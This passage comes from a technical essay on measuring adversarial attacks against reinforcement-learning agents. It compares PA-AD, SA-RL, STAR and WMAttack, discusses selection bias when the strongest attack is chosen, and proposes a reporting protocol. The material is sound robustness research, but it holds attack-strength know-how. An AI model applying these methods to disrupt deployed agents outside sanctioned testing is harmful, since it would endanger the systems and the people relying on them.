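FAB does more damage than the two attacks with lower net cost and has a lower net cost than the two that do more damage, so none of the others dominates it. But it scores higher than APGD-DLR only if the weight on net cost is below 1.5, and higher than PhysCond-WMA only if the weight is above 5.4. No weight meets both conditions, so an evaluator with a cost limit of 0.75 would want FAB but could never find it by adjusting the weight.

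An evaluator who would trade damage for cost at a fixed rate loses nothing from this problem, because the medium attack is never the best choice at any fixed rate. The problem is serious mainly when the evaluator has a hard limit, or when different readers would accept different costs. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018) argues for methods based on the Pareto front because the front may not be convex. In one of its tasks, though, a weighted sum with randomly varying weights did about as well.

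Other single scores can select the medium attack. Tchebycheff scoring, for example, compares each attack with an ideal on every measure and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the ideal is a damage of 1 at no cost, the largest shortfalls are 0.8, 0.5 and 1, so it picks the medium attack. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies with several goals, got its most reliable results on strongly non-convex fronts with a smoothed version of this score. It also notes that the ideal is usually unknown in reinforcement learning, so the program has to estimate it as it runs. The evaluator also still has to choose weights.

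### Separate columns, fixed limits and curves

The simplest alternative to a combined score is to report its parts separately and let readers weigh them. Wang and colleagues report the reward drop, the change in action probabilities, how much the perturbation changes from frame to frame, and how closely the altered image resembles the original. In Pong, the CIVA attack cut the reward by 86% and the MAD attack cut it by 67%, but MAD's images were more similar to the originals, scoring 0.864 against CIVA's 0.566, where 1 means identical. CIVA is the stronger attack if nobody is watching the screen, but MAD may be the better choice if an operator might notice the changes.

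The same paper shows the trade-off between damage and smoothness by reporting them in separate columns. CIVA smooths its perturbations over time. Without the smoothing, the reward drop on walker walk was slightly larger (26.84% against 26.07%), but the perturbation changed nearly three times as much between frames. Wang and colleagues kept the smoothing, but they published both rows, so someone interested only in damage can use the unsmoothed version.

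When damage and cost are reported in separate columns, a search program still needs a rule for choosing between attacks. The evaluator can set a limit on each cost and look for the attack with the largest reward drop within those limits. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) notes that limiting all the objectives except one can find options on the non-convex parts of a Pareto front, although it takes more computing than a weighted sum. It can also avoid the work of mapping the whole front, which *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* calls unnecessary when the limits are known in advance.

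In Alien, a limit of two minutes per evaluation would select APGD-CE, with a $D$ of 0.671, and a limit of half an hour would select PhysCond-WMA, with 0.722. The unit of time no longer affects the choice, since two minutes and 120 seconds are the same limit. The hardware still does, unless the evaluator limits the number of optimisation steps instead of the time. Someone also has to choose the limits, but a limit of two minutes per test is easier to defend than a weight of 0.15 on a logarithm.

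A curve can serve readers who have different limits. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang and colleagues measure return at several perturbation budgets, then divide the area under the curve by the range of budgets and by the benchmark's full score, which is 1,000 for the control suite. A higher result means a more robust policy. For example, if a victim's return is 900 with no attack, 600 at a budget of 4/255 and 300 at 8/255, the average height of the curve is 750 over the first half and 450 over the second. The overall average is 600, which gives a result of 0.60.

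Attacks with different curves can have the same area. A second attack that leaves the same victim with 750 points at 4/255 and none at 8/255 also gives 0.60, although it is weaker than the first attack at the smaller budget and much stronger at the larger one. The result also depends on the largest budget included, since the first attack gives 0.75 if the curve ends at 4/255.

Zhang and colleagues call their measure "clean-normalized", but they divide by the same number for every victim. Without an attack, their Dreamer agent averaged 943 on the control tasks and their Dreamer-Pro agent 859, so the two agents' scores would differ by 0.08 even if neither lost any reward under attack. Their published averages also combine one-step and ten-step attacks, which makes a policy look more robust than it would under the stronger attack alone. Printing the curve for each attack would avoid both problems.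 An evaluator could also draw this kind of curve for running time by plotting the largest drop found within each time limit.

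## Errors from searching for the strongest attack and from few test episodes

A weak or badly tuned attack produces a smaller reward drop than the victim could suffer under a stronger one. But if the evaluator tries many attacks on a few episodes each and reports the largest drop, that figure is probably higher than the drop the chosen attack causes on average.

For a given victim and perturbation budget, let $\Delta_{\max}(\epsilon)$ be the largest expected drop that any allowed attack can cause. Every attack $\delta$ within the budget then satisfies

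$$J_0 - J_\delta \le \Delta_{\max}(\epsilon).$$

Apart from sampling error, a measured drop is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case drop. Certification methods, the subject of *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), give an upper bound by proving a level below which the victim's performance can't fall.

### What stronger attacks showed about earlier ones

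Early attacks optimised each perturbation for its effect on the current action. SA-RL instead trains an attacker to minimise the victim's total reward. This can in principle find the strongest attack, but on Atari the attacker has to set thousands of pixel values at every step.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces PA-AD, an attack in which a learned "director" picks an action for a DQN victim to take and a gradient method computes a perturbation that pushes the victim towards it. In Pong, the director has only six actions to choose from. The paper proves that the best possible director gives the strongest possible attack, provided the gradient method also solves its part exactly. In practice, training may not find the best director, and the gradient method may not find an exact solution.

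The next table shows average returns of undefended DQN policies over 1,000 episodes. Attacks in the same row have the same budget. The "one-frame" column gives the return under the best of four gradient attacks that ignore later steps.

| Game (budget) | Clean | Random noise | Best one-frame attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (0.0002) | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing (0.001) | 96 | 95 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
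| Road Runner (0.0005) | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway (0.0003) | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |

The Pong budget is about a twentieth of one 8-bit brightness level. At that budget, an evaluator who tried only SA-RL would have recorded a drop of 1 point for a victim that can lose all 42. SA-RL trained for as many steps as PA-AD but didn't converge on a good attack, so an attack that is optimal in theory can still give a very poor lower bound on the possible drop.

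Tuning the attack matters just as much. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL with 216 combinations of settings against a simulated walking robot that earns 4,472 points without an attack. Most combinations left the robot with 4,000 to 4,500 points, and only one reduced its score to between 1,000 and 2,000.

Stronger attacks also showed that some policies were less robust than they had seemed. With perturbations limited to 3/255, a RADIAL-DQN agent playing Road Runner scored 39,866 points under one gradient attack, 9,808 under another and 1,366 under PA-AD. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) likewise notes that early robust training methods did not withstand stronger attacks.

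A defence can also be too closely fitted to one attacker. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* describes ATLA, which alternates between training an SA-RL attacker and training the policy against it. In tests by Sun and colleagues, an ATLA policy for a four-legged simulated robot kept 3,765 of its 5,359 points under SA-RL but only 220 under PA-AD. But PA-AD failed to lower the return of SA-DQN in Bank Heist at 1/255, where that policy has a certificate for over 98% of its actions.

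Later attacks have raised the lower bound again, though sometimes by less. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker called STAR to concentrate on the parts of an observation that matter most. They tested it on Aliengo, a simulated four-legged robot, with a budget of 0.025 and 20 episodes per attack.

| Attack on Aliengo | Reward drop |
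|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.5% |
| One-step gradient attack | 13.0% |
| Best of 15 gradient attack settings | 28.4% |
| STAR | 33.9% |

Trying more gradient attacks closed about three quarters of the gap between the one-step attack and STAR. On a second robot, ANYmal, the best gradient attack reached 38.2% and STAR reached 45.4%.

The learned attack of He and colleagues also did well against defended policies. A DQN Pong player trained on perturbed observations scored 17.9 without an attack, 16.1 under a one-step attack, −4.7 under PA-AD and −10.2 under their attack. In Breakout, they found PA-AD weaker than the one-step attack (the player scored 46.4 under PA-AD and 34.3 under the one-step attack), while Sun's team had found it stronger. The victim policies and attack budgets differ, so both results may be right. But researchers may also tune rival attacks less carefully than their own,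 which is a reason to distrust any ranking based on one team's baselines.

When several attacks are available, the strongest one gives the best lower bound on the damage an attacker can do. Averaging over attacks can rank the attacked policies differently. Sun's team ranked defended policies by such an average, and on the walking robot SA-PPO scored higher than ATLA (3,259 against 3,178). Under the strongest attack, ATLA did slightly better than SA-PPO (1,224 against 1,042).

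### Choosing the luckiest attack

Suppose every attack configuration lowers a victim's average return by 10 points, and returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 5. An evaluator tests each configuration on a few episodes and reports the largest average drop. The table shows what the evaluator would report on average, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Configurations tried | 4 episodes each | 16 episodes each | 100 episodes each |
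|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 12.9 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 14.7 | 12.3 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 16.3 | 13.1 | 11.3 |

These attacks are all equally strong. The winner had the luckiest episodes, and on new episodes its drop would be about 10. The error also distorts comparisons between search methods. With four episodes per configuration, a method that tries 100 configurations would seem 3.4 points better than one that tries five.

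This error doesn't cancel the first one. If the strongest possible attack reduces the victim's reward by 20 points, a reported drop of 14.7 overstates the effect of the chosen attack and still understates the worst case.

Picking the strongest of many attacks inflates the measured reward drop only slightly when the drop is large compared with the noise. For the simulated robots, Sun's team reported the strongest of 50 trained attackers. On the walking robot, the return under that attacker had a standard deviation of 130 over 50 episodes, so the mean has a standard error of about 18. Even if all 50 attackers were equally strong and equally variable, picking the best would add only about 41 points to a drop of 3,668.

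Random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, can cause the same problem. Guo and colleagues include a seed in their definition of an attack configuration, so a search that varies the seed could pick a lucky one instead of a good attack. They kept seeds consistent across the methods they compared, which makes the comparison fairer, but checking whether the best result was due to luck requires running that attack again with new seeds.

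### How many episodes a guarantee needs

Guo and colleagues give a bound on the sampling error of $U$, their combined attack score. It holds for all the configurations at once, so it remains valid after the search picks the best. For $N$ configurations, $m$ episodes each and a chance $p$ that the guarantee fails, the bound is

$$\zeta = \left(\frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{|J_0| + 1} + 0.25\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4N/p)}{2m}} .$$

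The first term in the brackets is the range of possible returns, on the scale of $D$. The 0.25 is the weight on the flip rate.

In Pong, where returns span 42 points, take a clean return of 20, with 1,000 configurations, 10 episodes each and 95% confidence:

$$\zeta = \left(\frac{42}{21} + 0.25\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(80{,}000)}{20}} \approx 2.25 \times 0.75 \approx 1.7 .$$

Each measured $U$ is then within about 1.7 of its true value. That is almost no information, because damage and flips together can change $U$ by only 2.25 in this game. The guarantee for the choice itself is twice as wide, since the best-looking configuration may have been lucky and the true best unlucky. To bring the error down to 0.1, the evaluator would need

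$$m = \frac{\ln(80{,}000)}{2}\left(\frac{2.25}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}900$$

episodes for every configuration, or 2.9 million games in total.

The bound is this loose mainly because it uses only the range of the returns, so it must hold even for a victim that wins half its games 21–0 and loses the rest 0–21. Real returns usually vary much less. Under one of the gradient attacks in Sun's Pong tests, the standard deviation was 4 points. With that spread, the usual 95% interval from ten episodes is about ±0.14 on the scale of $D$, while a bound based only on the range gives ±0.86 for the same single configuration. Covering 1,000 configurations instead of one has a smaller effect, raising the error in $U$ from about 1.05 to 1.7.

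The bound is also incomplete because it treats the clean return as known exactly and assumes that errors in the time and variability terms are negligible or already covered.

A bootstrap interval on new episodes takes much less computation but measures something narrower, the reward drop that one chosen attack causes in one victim. After the search has chosen a configuration, the evaluator plays perhaps 50 new episodes with that attack and 50 without, then resamples both sets to get a 95% interval for the drop. The interval needs no correction for the other 999 configurations, because the evaluator chose this one before seeing the new episodes. It doesn't estimate the worst case or show whether another run of the search would find a stronger attack.

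The bootstrap can understate uncertainty when the victim gets the worst score in every game. If all ten attacked games end at −21, every resampled set has the same average, so the estimated uncertainty in the attacked return is zero. Yet after ten identical games, up to 26% of games could still end differently, at 95% confidence. With 100 identical games, that limit falls to 3%.

### Short trials, then confirmation

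Guo and colleagues use a "scout-confirm" protocol, in which short trials are followed by longer retests of the promising candidates. It saves time on weak configurations and can also reduce selection error. In the example with equal attacks, the best of 20 configurations seemed to cause a drop of 14.7 points after four episodes each. If the evaluator retests five of them on 16 new episodes each and reports the best new average, the expected drop is 11.5 points. Averaging the old and new episodes together would keep some of the luck from the first trials. Testing the winner once more, on episodes not used to choose it, brings the expected drop back to 10 points.

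The WMAttack results fell noticeably between the first round of search and the end.

| WMAttack, mean over games and attack families | First round | End of search |
|---|---|---|
| Reward drop, $D$ | 0.770 | 0.665 |
| Flip rate, $F$ | 0.573 | 0.568 |
| Utility, $U$ | 0.397 | 0.020 |

A search that keeps its best configuration shouldn't get worse, so the two columns probably come from different kinds of test. Guo and colleagues don't explain the fall, so the causes suggested here are inferences.

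Selection could explain the lower $D$, if the search chose configurations that did well by luck in short trials and then did worse in longer ones. Versions of the search without retrieval, feedback or both also lost between 0.07 and 0.10, which suggests that the drop came from the testing rather than from one search method. The program also chooses by $U$, so it may have lowered $D$ by replacing some damaging but slow attacks with faster ones.

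The lower $D$ accounts for only 0.105 of the 0.377 fall in $U$, and the flip rate for about 0.001. The remaining 0.27 must come from the penalties for time and variability. If it all came from time, a typical final test took about six times as long as a first-round test, which could happen if final tests covered more episodes.

The final mean drop of 0.665 is lower than the study's headline figure of 1.034 because it averages all 104 pairs of game and attack family, including families that work badly on a particular game. The headline figure averages only the selected attack for each of the 26 games. In Private Eye, the four families have an average $D$ of 1.99, while the selected attack has a $D$ of 7.146. That game alone accounts for just over half of the gap between the two means.

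Both averages are valid. The lower one describes a typical family after tuning, and the higher one describes an attacker who can choose among four families. But the higher average involves one more selection, so retesting it on new episodes is more important. In Private Eye, where the standard deviation of the returns may be 11 times the clean return, an average over ten episodes would have a standard error of about 3.5 in $D$.

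### Unequal budgets and search times

The selected Atari attacks in the WMAttack study have different perturbation budgets.

| Budget of the selected attack | 8/255 | 10/255 | 20/255 | 22/255 | 26/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 7 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 1 |

The drops for different games therefore do not all use the same $\epsilon$. For example, the Krull victim has a $D$ of 0.611 at 20/255, and the Asterix victim has a $D$ of 0.775 at 8/255. These victims probably differ more in robustness than in $D$, because the attack on Asterix did more damage with less than half the budget. All the selected attacks on control tasks use 10/255, so those drops are easier to compare with one another than with the Atari drops.

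Budgets also affect the comparison between DreamerV2 and DreamerV3. The five listed DreamerV2 results all use 10/255. For Alien, Amidar and Bank Heist, the attack on DreamerV3 had twice that budget, so its larger drops may not mean that DreamerV3 is easier to attack. Assault and Asterix provide better evidence, because DreamerV3 lost more in those games even though the attack on it had a smaller budget, 8/255.

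WMAttack also searched for longer than the baselines. On Atari, it took an average of 106 minutes per game, compared with 77 for the Claudini-style baseline and 73 for random search. On the control tasks, it took 120 minutes, about twice as long as either baseline. A method with more time can run longer tests or attacks that need more computation.

Extra time is unlikely to explain the whole lead. With the APGD-DLR family on Atari, WMAttack's mean $U$ was 0.269 after one configuration, while the baselines had reached 0.095 and 0.029 after eight configurations. With FAB, both baselines were ahead after eight. However, WMAttack's early lead depends on records of earlier searches on similar tasks, and the 106 minutes probably don't include the time those searches took. A fairer comparison would give every method the same total time and plot the best attack found so far against time used, with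 each point retested on new episodes. Without the retest, even a search among equally good attacks would seem to improve over time.

### Curves of return against ε

Measuring the return at several fixed budgets avoids comparing attacks with different budgets. Sun and colleagues' results on Bank Heist illustrate this with two victims, an ordinary A2C policy and one trained against PA-AD. MinBest is a gradient attack that lowers the probability of the victim's preferred action.

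| Victim and attack | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | Average height of curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random noise | 1,228 | 1,223 | 1,064 | 1,171 |
| Ordinary, MinBest | 1,228 | 972 | 697 | 923 |
| Ordinary, PA-AD | 1,228 | 436 | 284 | 517 |
| Defended, MinBest | 1,076 | 957 | 842 | 939 |
| Defended, PA-AD | 1,076 | 862 | 757 | 863 |

The last column is the area under the curve divided by the range of budgets, calculated here by joining the points with straight lines. For the ordinary victim under PA-AD, it is

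$$\frac{1}{3}\left[\frac{1{,}228 + 436}{2} \times 1 + \frac{436 + 284}{2} \times 2\right] \approx 517 .$$

The two victims look almost equally robust under MinBest, at 923 and 939, but differ by 346 points under PA-AD. A full curve therefore doesn't make up for a weak attack. With only three budgets, the area also depends heavily on the straight lines between them.

A curve of return against perturbation budget can reveal some failures of the search. Any perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 20/255, so the victim's worst-case return cannot rise as the budget grows. If the measured return rises by more than chance would explain, the attack at the larger budget was not the strongest available. The evaluator can add the strongest attacks found at smaller budgets to the candidates at each larger budget, then retest the strongest candidate.

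### A random-noise control

A large drop in reward doesn't show that the attacker's calculations had any effect, because a large enough disturbance will ruin most policies. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) tested this on Cartpole, Space Invaders and Pong in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*. Their attacker could only watch the victim play. It trained a model to predict the victim's actions and computed perturbations against that model.

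In Cartpole, these perturbations changed the victim's actions more often than random noise of the same size. But across the three games, they reduced the reward only slightly more than noise did, if at all, and the results varied widely over 20 runs. Zhao and colleagues concluded that random noise should be the baseline for such attacks.

White-box attacks often pass this test easily, as in Sun's Pong results, but the control is still worth running at large budgets. The "random search" baseline in the WMAttack study randomizes only the attack settings, so it differs from this control.

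### A reporting protocol

The following example uses invented numbers for a game in which the lowest score is 0.

1. **Fix the conditions.** Before the search, the evaluator names the victim, sets the budget at 8/255 and gives every search method the same total time. The rule is to choose the attack with the lowest mean return.
2. **Search and confirm.** One method tries 40 configurations on five episodes each, then retests the best five on 20 new episodes each. The winner seems to cost the victim 285 points in the short trials and 262 in the retest.
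3. **Test the winner on fresh seeds.** The evaluator plays 100 new episodes with the chosen attack, 100 with random noise at 8/255 and 100 with no attack. None of these episodes influences the choice.
4. **Publish the returns and intervals.** The standard deviations are 60 without an attack, 70 with noise and 90 under the attack, which give these results:

| 100 new episodes each | Mean return | Reward drop | 95% interval for the drop |
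|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 400 | | |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 385 | 15 | −3 to 33 |
| Chosen attack, 8/255 | 150 | 250 | 229 to 271 |

5. **Repeat at other budgets.** The evaluator runs the same procedure at 2/255 and 4/255 to draw a curve, and releases every episode's return along with the full settings of each chosen attack.

The headline drop is 250, not 285 or 262. Since the table includes the clean return, readers can calculate $D$ as 250/401 = 0.62 or use another divisor. They can also see that noise of the same size does little or no harm. The evaluator can state that an attack within 8/255 takes away about 250 of this victim's 400 points, and that a stronger attack might take away more.
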